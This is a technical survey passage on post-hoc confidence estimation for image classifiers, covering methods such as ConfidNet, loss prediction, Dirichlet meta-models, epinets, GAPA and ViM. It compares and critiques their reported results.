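| TCP ratio, squared error | – | 48.78 | 51.35 |
| Label, cross-entropy | 50.00 | 47.95 | 48.96 |
| Label, focal loss | 49.96 | 47.76 | – |
| Ranking loss | 48.11 | 44.04 | – |

TCP worked better than the label as a training target on all three datasets. On SVHN, the difference was only 0.7 points, less than the 1.08-point spread in ConfidNet's results over five runs. Corbière and colleagues suggest that TCP helps because it provides finer information about each prediction, which matters most when errors are scarce.

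Singh and colleagues' results are less favourable to plain TCP. Their main classifier identifies rāgas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second clips, and was right about eight times for every error. With ordinary training, TCP and the label had almost the same AUPR-Error, 25.4% and 25.9%, well below MSP's 50.6%. TCPα reached 74.3%. A second classifier, which detects vocal ornaments, was right only about twice for every error. On that classifier, TCPα scored highest at 86.0%, and the label beat TCP by 81.6% to 76.6%.

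Lafon and colleagues also found that labels marking each prediction as right or wrong were a better training target than the loss when the classifier made many errors. Their classifier, CLIP, had not trained on the class labels of their 13 datasets and was right on 62.7% of images on average. On ImageNet, their confidence model, ViLU, had an AUROC of 88.6% when trained on the right-or-wrong labels and 84.8% when trained with squared error to predict CLIP's loss. On CIFAR-10, the results were 97.7% and 95.1%.

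These results suggest using TCP or a variant when errors are scarce and the label when errors are plentiful. CamVid is an exception, because TCP beat the label there even though every pixel is an example.

### Confidence models that predict the loss

For some tasks, predicting the size of the error is more useful than predicting whether the output is right or wrong. For example, a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph is usually off by some distance. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) proposed a small module that predicts the loss for any task, and used it to choose which unlabelled images people should label next. The module averages the output of each of several layers over image positions, turns each averaged output into 128 numbers, and combines them into one predicted loss.

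The module trains together with the main network, whose losses shrink as it improves. Yoo and Kweon first tried squared error, but the module mostly followed this overall decline and did not learn which images were harder. They then compared images in pairs. If image i has a larger true loss than image j, and l̂ is the predicted loss, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (l̂ᵢ − l̂ⱼ))

Predictions of 2.5 and 2.0 give a penalty of 0.5, and the penalty reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. The penalty depends only on this gap, so a general decline in losses does not affect it. A frozen classifier's losses do not decline, which may be why squared error worked for ConfidNet and a ranking loss did not.

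The module ordered about 91% of image pairs correctly on CIFAR-10, 75% for joint positions and 70% for object detection. These figures are not AUROCs, because many pairs consist of two correct predictions. For joint positions, the predicted loss correlated at 0.68 with the true loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy. The benefit for classification was small. After the final round of labelling, accuracy was 91.0% with the module and 90.6% with entropy.

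Image segmentation uses a similar target. A segmentation network outlines an object with a mask. The usual measure of a mask's quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover together. Two 100-pixel masks that share 80 pixels have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) adds a small output network, called a head, that estimates the IoU from the object's features and the predicted mask. The final confidence is this estimate multiplied by the classification score, so a mask with a class score of 0.9 and a predicted IoU of 0.67 gets 0.60.

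*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that outlines whatever object a user points to. The model includes a mask-quality head, trained with squared error to predict each mask's IoU. The paper's dataset contains over a billion masks on 11 million images. According to *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), the final masks came from prompting the model with a grid of points on each image and keeping the masks that were confident and stable. Any mask the head wrongly scored highly could therefore end up in the dataset.

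A separate confidence model can still help when the main model already has a confidence output trained with it. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines VGGT, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs and outputs its own confidence. Among image pairs with similar confidence, that output was near chance at predicting which reconstructions would fail. A probe trained on VGGT's features to predict failures did better.

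### Why errors are scarce

A classifier with 98% accuracy makes only 200 errors on 10,000 held-out examples. If 50 of these are set aside for testing, 150 remain for training, or an average of 15 per class in a ten-class problem. The 50 test errors also give an imprecise estimate of the confidence model's detection rate. If it catches half of them, the standard error of that rate is about seven percentage points. Collecting 1,000 errors would take 50,000 labelled examples, or 100,000 if the classifier's accuracy rose to 99%.

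A confidence model can easily have far more parameters than this. Tsiligkaridis used three dense layers of 600 units for CIFAR-10. The connections between these layers alone have 720,000 weights, or 3,600 for each of 200 errors.

CLIP makes errors easier to collect because it is less accurate. Lafon and colleagues needed only 2.5% of the ImageNet training data to train ViLU to beat CLIP's MSP. That is about 30,000 images, of which CLIP would misclassify roughly 11,000 at its average accuracy. But ViLU did not transfer as well to new datasets. After training on a large set of captioned images, it had a lower false positive rate than MSP on eight of 12 other datasets and a higher rate on four, although Lafon and colleagues write that it did better on all 12.

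### Training examples or held-out examples

The classifier's training set is much larger than a typical held-out set, but the classifier has already fitted its features and probabilities to those images. If it is trained on an image it would otherwise have got wrong, it may give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and produce features close to those of other images in that class. The confidence model then learns to assign high confidence to similar images, even though the classifier may get many new ones wrong. The few training images that the classifier still gets wrong can also be unusual, such as those with incorrect labels.

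Despite these problems, Corbière and colleagues usually got better results from the training set than from a held-out set of 10% of the examples. The table gives their AUPR-Error in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Classifier | MSP | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron | 47.25 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
| MNIST convolutional network | 36.08 | 45.45 | 31.90 |
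| SVHN | 46.20 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

When trained on held-out examples, ConfidNet did worse than MSP on the three digit-classification tasks. The MNIST classifiers had accuracies above 97%, so 6,000 held-out digits contained fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images and 65.96% of the held-out ones, so the two sets contained similar numbers of errors, about 2,000 among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images. There, ConfidNet did slightly better when trained on the held-out images than on the classifier's training images, though the difference is within the spread between runs.

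Holding out more data would supply more errors but leave less data for training the classifier. Corbière and colleagues kept the held-out set small to avoid lowering the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is already trained, collecting new labelled data doesn't lower its accuracy, but at 98% accuracy it takes 50 labels on average to find one error. Corbière and colleagues suggest creating more errors by heavily altering images, though these errors may differ from those the classifier makes in use.

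### The difficulty with cross-fitting

Cross-fitting makes better use of limited data than a single held-out set. With five-fold cross-fitting, five classifiers each train on four fifths of the examples and predict the remaining fifth, so every example has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. If the classifiers are right 92% of the time, 50,000 images provide 4,000 errors, compared with 400 from a 10% held-out set.

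This works well for MSP but poorly for penultimate features, because separately trained networks do not give their features the same meaning. Feature 17 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another. More generally, for any invertible matrix A,

Wz + b = (WA⁻¹)(Az) + b

so two networks can produce identical logits from the different features z and Az. A confidence model trained on features from five networks would be mixing five coordinate systems. The classifier in use is typically a sixth network, trained on all the data, with its own coordinates.

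One solution is to cross-fit using only signals that have the same meaning in every network, such as logits, MSP and predicted class, although the scale of the logits can still vary. Another is to freeze a pretrained encoder that has never trained on the task's labels and train only a new final layer in each fold, so that the features are the same in all five folds. Cross-fitting only the final layer of an ordinary classifier does not solve the problem, because its encoder has already trained on every example.

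### Giving errors more weight

When right predictions greatly outnumber errors, a confidence model can achieve a low average loss while learning little about the errors. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, studied this problem on ImageNet. Their confidence models were fine-tuned copies of two pretrained image networks, trained on the 1.2 million training images. Each produces a number z, here a single score and not the feature vector, which should be positive for right predictions and negative for errors. With s = z/(1 + |z|), which always lies between −1 and 1, the steep slope loss is

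- exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺) for a right prediction
- exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻) for a wrong prediction

The signs here follow Luo and colleagues' description of the loss, since their printed formula reverses them. For one of the two networks, a vision transformer, they set α⁺ to 1 and α⁻ to 3. The loss is then at most 2.35 for a correct prediction with a very low score, and up to 20.04 for a wrong prediction with a very high score.

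The vision transformer was right on 83.9% of the validation images. At a threshold of 0.5, a confidence model trained with cross-entropy on the label flagged 0.02% of the transformer's errors, and one trained with the steep slope loss flagged 38.3%. The threshold exaggerates the difference, because a model that outputs 0.84 for every image also flags nothing. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 51.6% with cross-entropy, 60.1% with TCP and 73.7% with the steep slope loss.

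Luo and colleagues' AUPR-Error fell from 15.8% with cross-entropy to 10.3% with the steep slope loss, but the second figure is incompatible with the AUROC of 73.7%, which must give an AUPR-Error above 23% when 16.1% of predictions are wrong. The calculation may have flagged the most confident predictions first. More seriously, they report no MSP result for ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the steep slope loss beats the standard baseline there. On CIFAR-10, where they did include MSP, the steep slope loss was only slightly better than TCP, with an AUPR-Error of 50.3% against 49.9%.

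Another approach is to fix the share of errors in each training batch. Singh and colleagues put 20 errors in every batch of 64 and gave more weight to errors from rarer classes. On the rāga clips, this raised AUPR-Error from 25.4% to 83.1% for TCP and from 74.3% to 96.0% for TCPα. But duplicating the errors, which also repeats them during training, gave only 29.9% for TCPα, so it is unclear why the fixed share worked so well. On a second collection of recordings, the TCPα model had an AUROC of 62.6% without fine-tuning, compared with 80.6% for MSP. Fine-tuning on 5% of the labelled examples from the new collection raised the TCPα model's AUROC to 98.2%.

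Giving errors more weight also changes what the output means. If each error counts w times in a cross-entropy loss, the best output for a prediction with a chance p of being right becomes

p / (p + w(1 − p))

With w = 9, a prediction that is right 95% of the time gets an output of 0.68. The weighting leaves a perfect ranking unchanged, but the scores need recalibrating before they can be read as probabilities. Lafon and colleagues use a milder weight, log(1 + right/wrong), computed for each batch. This weight is 2.3 when 90% of predictions are right, and using it improved AUROC by less than one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

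### A training procedure

For a finished classifier and a new set of labelled examples, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Freeze the classifier and turn off dropout and any other random behaviour, so that the same input always gives the same signals.
2. Divide the new examples into parts for fitting, tuning and testing. Keep related examples, such as scans of one patient, in the same part, and count the errors in each. With 200 errors in total, 120, 40 and 40 would be a sensible division.
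3. Run the classifier once on every example. Save the features, logits, predicted class and TCP, along with whether the prediction was right.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the log-odds of MSP, with the right/wrong label as the target. This gives a simple learned baseline.
5. Add the other signals one at a time, scaling them with statistics from the fitting part only. Keep a signal only if it improves AUROC on the tuning part.
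6. If there are enough errors, try a small neural network with the label, TCP and TCPα as targets. For tasks such as segmentation, use the loss or IoU.
7. Train the best version with and without extra weight on errors, and keep the weighting only if it helps on the tuning part.
8. Recalibrate the output on the tuning part so that it matches the observed share of right predictions, then choose a threshold for the required coverage or risk.
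9. Compare the result with plain MSP on the test part, once. If the confidence model is not clearly better, use MSP.
10. Repeat the procedure whenever the classifier is retrained, because its features may have new coordinates.

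## Estimators that output a distribution instead of a single score

ConfidNet and similar confidence models output one score per input. A low score can mean that the input is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or unfamiliar (epistemic uncertainty), but the score alone does not show which. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives the example of a drawing to which a classifier assigns probability 0.5 each for "rabbit" and "duck". People may be evenly split over the drawing, or they may all agree on a label that the classifier has not yet learned.

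The two cases differ when two people label the same drawing. Their labels match half the time if people split evenly between two labels, but always match if everyone agrees, even when the classifier cannot predict which label people will choose. To express this difference, an estimator has to output a distribution over possible predictions. The designs below do this by adding a module to a frozen classifier.

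### Two Dirichlet distributions with the same mean

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter αc for each class c, and its density is proportional to the product of πc^(αc − 1) over all classes, where πc is the probability of class c. The mean of πc is αc/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters.

With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) make every split of the probability equally plausible, while (50, 50) put about two thirds of the distribution between 0.45 and 0.55. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, observing one label adds 1 to that label's parameter, so a single "rabbit" label moves the first mean to 0.67 and the second only to 0.505.

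| Measure | Dirichlet (1, 1) | Dirichlet (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mean probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Chance that two labels match | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Mutual information | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Differential entropy | 0 | −1.58 |
| Precision, α₀ | 2 | 100 |

The first two measures capture total uncertainty and cannot separate the two distributions. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions in the distribution, so it is high when those predictions disagree. Differential entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and low precision also indicates a wide spread.

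### The Dirichlet meta-model

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, train a second model that reads several hidden layers of the frozen classifier and outputs the Dirichlet parameters. In VGG-16, an image network, it reads the outputs of the pooling layers. A small stack of fully connected layers reduces each output to one number per class. (Shen and colleagues call these stacks linear layers, although they contain ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero.) A final layer combines the reduced outputs into one number per class, and the exponential of each number is the parameter αc.

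The meta-model trains on the same images as the classifier. For an image with label y, training maximises

ψ(αy) − ψ(α₀) − λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, and the first two terms together equal the expected log-probability of the correct label. The last term penalizes distance from the flat Dirichlet, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight λ was 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

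Shen and colleagues also changed the rule for when to stop training. They set aside 20% of the training images and made altered copies by shuffling pixels, blurring and changing the contrast. They stopped training when the meta-model was best at telling the altered copies from the originals. One of their test sets uses the same three alterations, so the AUROC of 100% on that set does not show that the method works on new kinds of corruption.

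The table gives the AUROC in percent for telling CIFAR-10 images from four other collections, with several reduced versions of the method for comparison.

| Version and score | House numbers | Clothing | Classrooms | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier, entropy | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Retrained last layer, no Dirichlet, entropy | 93.0 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| Dirichlet on last layer only, mutual information | 90.6 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 88.8 |
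| Several layers, no Dirichlet, entropy | 94.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| Full meta-model, entropy | 96.3 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| Full meta-model, mutual information | 100.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.1 |

The large gains required both the earlier layers and the Dirichlet output. With only the last layer, the Dirichlet version did no better than an ordinary last layer retrained with the new stopping rule. The full version still reached AUROCs between 95.4% and 99.9% with a tenth of the training data. The gains were less even on CIFAR-100. Mutual information raised the AUROC from 76.2% to 94.3% on house numbers, but only from 80.1% to 81.9% on classrooms, where the spread between runs was 4.7 points.

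The meta-model was much less useful for detecting mistakes. Its largest mean probability had an AUROC of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.1% and 86.8% for the base classifier's MSP. AUPR-Error rose from 46.6% to 54.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.7% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100. However, the meta-model makes its own class predictions, so its results measure how well it detects its own mistakes, not the frozen classifier's. Its AUPR-Error may be higher only because it made more mistakes.

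### Whether the spread measures ignorance

The training loss is a reason to doubt that precision reflects how much the meta-model has learned. If an input's labels occur with probabilities p, the expected loss is lowest when α = 1 + p/λ. With ten classes and λ = 0.001, the best output for a clear image is 1,001 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. For an image that people split evenly between two classes, it is 501 for each of those two and 1 for every other class. Both outputs sum to a precision of 1,010, and this would be the same whether the training set contained a hundred such images or a million.

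A meta-model of limited size that is stopped early will not reach this optimum everywhere. But the loss has no term that lowers the precision on unfamiliar inputs. If the precision falls on such inputs, the cause is how the network extrapolates from its training images, together with a stopping rule that selects for this behaviour.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) criticised evidential deep learning, the family of methods that train a network to output Dirichlet parameters directly. According to *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026), the criticism is that current training procedures do not guarantee a faithful model of epistemic uncertainty. The 2024 paper's seven authors include all six people who wrote the Dirichlet meta-model paper.

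Chun and colleagues largely accept the theoretical point and describe their method's benefits as mostly empirical. They argue that practical use requires consistent improvements across datasets and architectures. Their Evidential Transformation Network reads the classifier's last hidden layer and predicts a distribution over a single positive number A. To get the Dirichlet parameters, it multiplies all the logits by A, applies the softplus function log(1 + eˣ) to keep them positive, and adds the same learned constant b to each. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 and b = 1, the precision (the sum of the parameters) is 10.5 when A = 1 and 38.0 when A = 5. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The final prediction averages 20 samples of A.

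This design needs far less data than the meta-model. Chun and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to give uncertainty estimates using 20% of the ImageNet validation set (10,000 images, or about ten per class). Their network kept the classifier's accuracy of 79.6%, while the Dirichlet meta-model classified only 2.5% of images correctly. That failure reflects the small adaptation set, since the 2022 experiments used the classifier's full training set. The meta-model still had the highest AUROC in the comparison for detecting its own mistakes, 92.5%, but that figure means little without the accuracy.

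The results give little evidence that the spread of the Dirichlet is what helps. On three collections of unusual images, the Evidential Transformation Network's mutual information separated them from ordinary ImageNet images with AUROCs between 74.1% and 77.2%. Its largest mean probability, a single score, did better on all three, at 78.3% to 81.8%. On CIFAR-10 the two measures performed almost equally well.

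Multiplying the logits by the same learned number for every image detected mistakes on ImageNet slightly better than the network's image-specific scaling. The main comparison also lacks the most important baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the original ResNet-50. It uses an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on the 10,000 images, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 46.0%.

### Epinets

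An epinet is a small network whose output depends on a random vector, called the index, as well as on the classifier's features. Osband and colleagues add this output to the classifier's logits. With u for the index and z for the penultimate features, the combined logits are

f(x, u) = base(x) + epinet(sg[z], u)

The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the features as constants, so the epinet's errors do not change the layers that produce those features. In the ImageNet experiments, the base classifier was frozen anyway. Each index contained 30 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

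The epinet is the sum of a trainable network and a prior network, whose random weights stay fixed. The prior network makes the logits vary with the random index u even before training. Training draws random indices and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Because a training image has the same label for every index, the trainable network learns to cancel the prior network's variation on that image. It may fail to do so on an image unlike the training images, and the predictions then differ between indices.

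For example, suppose the index is a single number that can be 1 or −1, and the prior network adds 2u to the difference between two logits, where u is the index. On a familiar image, the trainable part might add −2u, so the prediction is the same for both values of the index. On an unfamiliar image, it might add only −0.5u, which leaves 1.5u. If the base classifier's logits are equal, the probability of the first class is 0.82 for one value and 0.18 for the other. The average is still 0.5, but the chance that two labels for the image match rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

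Some epinets also read the raw input. In the ImageNet version, the prior network includes 30 small convolutional networks that take the image as input. This could in principle help the epinet distinguish images whose differences were lost through feature collapse, but it also means that the epinet's results do not come from the classifier's features alone.

Osband and colleagues mainly judged epinets by joint log-loss, which scores the probability of a whole batch of labels. They made each batch of ten inputs by repeating two images. Repetition makes the measure very sensitive to the difference between ambiguity and missing knowledge. Suppose one image appears ten times with the same label. A model that gives the label a probability of 0.5 independently each time has a joint log-loss of 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. A model that is equally unsure of the label but certain that all ten will match has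 a joint log-loss of 0.693. On a single image, both models have a loss of 0.693.

On ImageNet, adding an epinet to networks of 50 to 200 layers made little difference to classification error or to log-loss on single images. Joint log-loss improved greatly, and a ResNet with an epinet beat an ensemble of 100 separately trained ResNet-50s while using fewer parameters than two of them. Training the epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base classifier. Even with 1,000 sampled indices per image, the epinet used less than half of the total computation. The advantage remained when Osband and colleagues cropped and flipped the repeated images, so it did not depend on the copies being identical.

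*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested the same trained models on three harder collections. ImageNet-A contains images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Adding an epinet barely changed accuracy on these images, which stayed below 10%. Average confidence across all the models was between 34% and 42%, and fewer than 5% of the images were misclassified with over 95% confidence. On ImageNet-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, the epinet reduced calibration error slightly but did not improve log-loss on single images. Joint log-loss again improved greatly on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

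ImageNet-O contains images from classes outside the classifier's 1,000. The epinet detected them better than the plain ResNet, but not much better than random guessing. The plain ResNets and the ensembles were on average more confident on these images than on familiar ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets are "far from the complete solution" and suggest that they need a stronger prior. However, the score in this test was the largest class probability after averaging over the indices, so the test does not show whether disagreement between indices would have revealed the unfamiliar images.

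### Gaussian Process Activations

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty inside the network and, for classification, requires no additional training. Its method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), replaces a layer's activation function, such as ReLU, with a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every point. GAPA sets the mean equal to the original activation function and stores values from the training data as observations. These observations match the mean exactly, so they leave it unchanged and only reduce the variance nearby.

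If a is a new input to the activation function, the variance for one neuron is

s²(a) = k(a, a) − kₐᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₐ

where k measures the similarity of two inputs, kₐ lists the similarities between a and the stored inputs, K holds the similarities among the stored inputs, and σ² is a small constant for numerical stability. With one stored input, a maximum variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and negligible σ², this becomes 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the distance from a to the stored input. The variance is 0 at the stored input, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

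The later layers carry the variance to the logits. A linear layer multiplies the variances by its squared weights and sums the results, and an activation function multiplies each variance by its squared slope. These rules treat the neurons as independent, which saves a lot of memory but ignores correlations between them.

GAPA leaves the mean logits unchanged but alters the class probabilities. Before the softmax, it divides each mean logit by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is that logit's variance. This can change which class has the highest probability. For example, logits of 4 and 3 with variances of 10 and 0 become 1.8 and 3. The guarantee of unchanged predictions therefore holds only if the predicted class comes from the mean logits.

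The table compares GAPA with the plain classifier and with VaLLA, a method that approximates a distribution over the network's weights. The classifiers are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images show house numbers. Log-loss measures the quality of the class probabilities, and lower is better.

| Network and method | AUROC, unfamiliar images | Log-loss | Setup time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
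| ResNet-44, plain | 88.5% | 0.275 | – | 0.76 s |
| ResNet-44, GAPA | 93.1% | 0.230 | 8 s | 2.85 s |
| ResNet-44, VaLLA | 92.8% | 0.201 | 16,700 s | 273 s |
| ResNet-56, plain | 92.4% | 0.252 | – | 0.95 s |
| ResNet-56, GAPA | 95.3% | 0.230 | 10 s | 3.30 s |
| ResNet-56, VaLLA | 96.0% | 0.188 | 26,300 s | 364 s |

GAPA was about a hundred times faster than VaLLA at test time and detected unfamiliar images about as well, though VaLLA was clearly better on ResNet-20 (94.0% against 90.7%). GAPA's class probabilities were less accurate. On a small handwritten-digit classifier, GAPA raised the AUROC for detecting clothing images from 91.9% to 96.3% but increased calibration error from 0.005 to 0.016. These classification results do not show whether the variance tends to be higher when the classifier is wrong.

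Bergna and colleagues name memory as GAPA's main limitation. They tested it on the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has 3,072 numbers in each hidden state, and collected about 12 million activation vectors per layer. Storing these at four bytes per number would take nearly 150 GB per layer. Clustering them into 100,000 representative vectors reduces this to about 1.2 GB, and each calculation uses only the nearest 50 or so. GAPA was better at telling Wikipedia text from other web text than the best possible rescaling of the logits by a single temperature, but the test did not involve detecting wrong answers.

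### When the extra machinery is worth having

A system that only accepts or rejects labels makes the same decision for any two distributions with the same mean. The evidence favours a single score for this use, because the Dirichlet meta-model barely changed the AUROC for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on CIFAR-100, and epinets hardly changed predictions on single images.

A distribution is more useful than a single score for choosing which scans to label next. Joint predictions also matter when one decision depends on many uncertain labels. Osband and colleagues prove that, in such a problem, a model with a low log-loss on single inputs can still lead to decisions no better than random, while a sufficiently low joint log-loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

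Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also be a good reason to use an estimator that outputs a distribution. The Dirichlet meta-model is a reasonable choice if the original training set and several hidden layers are available. GAPA needs no labels for classification and suits a classifier whose logits must not change, if there is enough memory. The Evidential Transformation Network can work with a small labelled set, but its largest mean probability should be tried before its mutual information.

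The main image experiments on these methods compared familiar images with unfamiliar ones, or right answers with wrong ones, but not ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, which a single score cannot tell apart. A hospital could test this by collecting scans on which several radiologists disagree, along with scans from an unfamiliar machine on which they agree. If mutual information separates the two groups no better than MSP does, the distribution is not worth using to decide which scans to label.

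## What combining the signals gains in image classification

In the best-known early experiment on combining a classifier's signals into a single confidence score, adding the hidden layers did not improve the score when the training labels were clean, but improved it a great deal when many of them were wrong.

### A probe on every layer

Chen and colleagues attached a linear probe to each of 17 layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each probe is a small classifier that predicts the image's class from the output xᵢ of one layer:

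ŷᵢ = softmax(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

With ten classes, the probes produce 170 numbers per image. Each probe's numbers follow the base classifier's ranking of the classes, so the first is its score for the predicted class. A confidence model uses all 170 numbers to estimate the chance that the classifier is right. Chen and colleagues tried logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

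The first experiment used 30,000 images to train the classifier, another 10,000 to fit the probes and the confidence model, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The classifier's accuracy was 90.4%, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same design trained on 50,000 images. A second experiment replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong ones but left the test labels clean. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test added the CIFAR-100 test images, which belong to other classes, and counted every prediction on them as wrong. The table gives AUROC.

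| Confidence model | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels | Clean labels, OOD test | 30% wrong labels, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Black-box, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Black-box, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| White-box, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| White-box, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

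With clean labels, the boosted trees mainly used the last layer's scores for the top two classes. With wrong labels, they used layers 12 to 16 and made almost no use of the last layer. In that experiment, at a threshold that accepted 70% of the correct predictions, 95% of the accepted predictions were correct, compared with 87% for MSP. Adding the CIFAR-100 images lowered these figures to 71% and 54%.

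It is not entirely clear which labels were wrong. Chen and colleagues write that they changed the labels in the two sets of 10,000 images used to fit and tune the confidence model. That alone could not affect a classifier trained on the other 30,000 images, yet the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.4%. They also call this condition "noisy base", so the classifier's own training set very probably contained wrong labels too.

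Wrong labels also affect the confidence model's target. A correct prediction looks wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong one looks correct 3.3% of the time, when the random label matches it. If the true chance of being correct is p, the apparent chance is 0.033 + 0.667p. This rises with p, so a confidence model could still learn the correct ranking, although its scores would be too low.

The gap between 0.80 and 0.88 shows that the hidden layers held useful information that the black-box model could not get from the softmax output. That information need not be a special signal of uncertainty, because each probe is itself a classifier, trained on 10,000 images that were not used to train the base classifier. If the base classifier had fitted wrong labels, a probe on layer 16 could predict a different class, and that disagreement would suggest an error. Retraining only the final layer on the same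 10,000 images might have produced much of the gain, but Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Softmax for mistakes, features for unfamiliar inputs

The case for combining signals is stronger when a system has to reject both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis compared scores on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, which misclassified 19% of its test images. The table gives the AUROC in percent for separating correct predictions from mistakes and from unfamiliar images, averaged over five training runs. The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values in z, and the residual is the length of the part of z outside the main subspace of the training features.

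| Score | Mistakes | Unfamiliar images, mean of nine sets | Random noise | Colonoscopy frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 95.8 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 97.5 |
| Feature norm | 48.1 | 78.2 | 97.4 | 77.0 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 58.5 | 91.3 | 38.1 |

The feature norm and the residual detected mistakes no better than guessing. Neither uses the final layer's weights, so neither can show that an image lies between two classes. Both beat MSP on random noise, though the residual was worse than guessing on colonoscopy frames. A feature score can therefore supplement MSP but is a poor replacement for it.

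The best feature score to add depends on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on four image datasets. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting mistakes for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting unfamiliar images with convolutional networks, Energy and the largest logit worked best when the images were similar to the training data, and scores based on feature geometry worked best when they were very different. With transformers, residuals and related scores were among the best regardless of how much the images differed from the training data.

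The same benchmark includes a method for choosing scores without any unfamiliar images. It uses eight measures of how tightly the training features cluster by class and how well the clusters align with the final layer's weights. The method made good choices for one convolutional architecture after being fitted on another, but a random shortlist of the same size did about as well on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers.

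### ViM adds an imaginary class

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) treats "unfamiliar" as an extra class and gives it a logit based on the residual. Wang and colleagues construct it in four steps.

1. Shift the origin of feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. If W has linearly independent rows, the logits become W(z − o), with no separate bias.
2. Put the shifted training features in the rows of a matrix X and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Those with the largest eigenvalues span the main subspace, and r is the length of the part of z − o outside it.
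3. Calculate α, the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average r. The virtual logit is v₀ = αr.
4. Add v₀ to the ordinary logits and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score:

ViM = exp(v₀) / (exp(v₀) + Σₖ exp(vₖ))

Inputs A and B in the earlier four-feature example have the same logits, 3, 1 and 0, but A's residual is 0 and B's is 6. With α = 0.5, the virtual logit is 0 for A and 3 for B, which gives ViM scores of 0.04 and 0.46. B now looks much less familiar than A.

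Rearranging the formula gives 1/ViM − 1 = Σₖ exp(vₖ) / exp(v₀). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log(1/ViM − 1) = αr − log Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The right-hand side is the scaled residual minus Energy, and it ranks inputs in the same order as ViM. ViM is therefore a weighted sum of two scores, with the weight α set in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six ImageNet networks with four sets of unfamiliar images. On their main convolutional network, ViM had a mean AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 84.1% for the residual alone, 78.5% for Energy alone and 86.6% for the best competing method. It also had the highest mean on the other five networks, but by only 0.2 to 1.7 points. On the main network, the gain was least convincing for photographs of plants and animals, where ViM came third. Those images had the smallest average residual of the four sets, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for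 textures.

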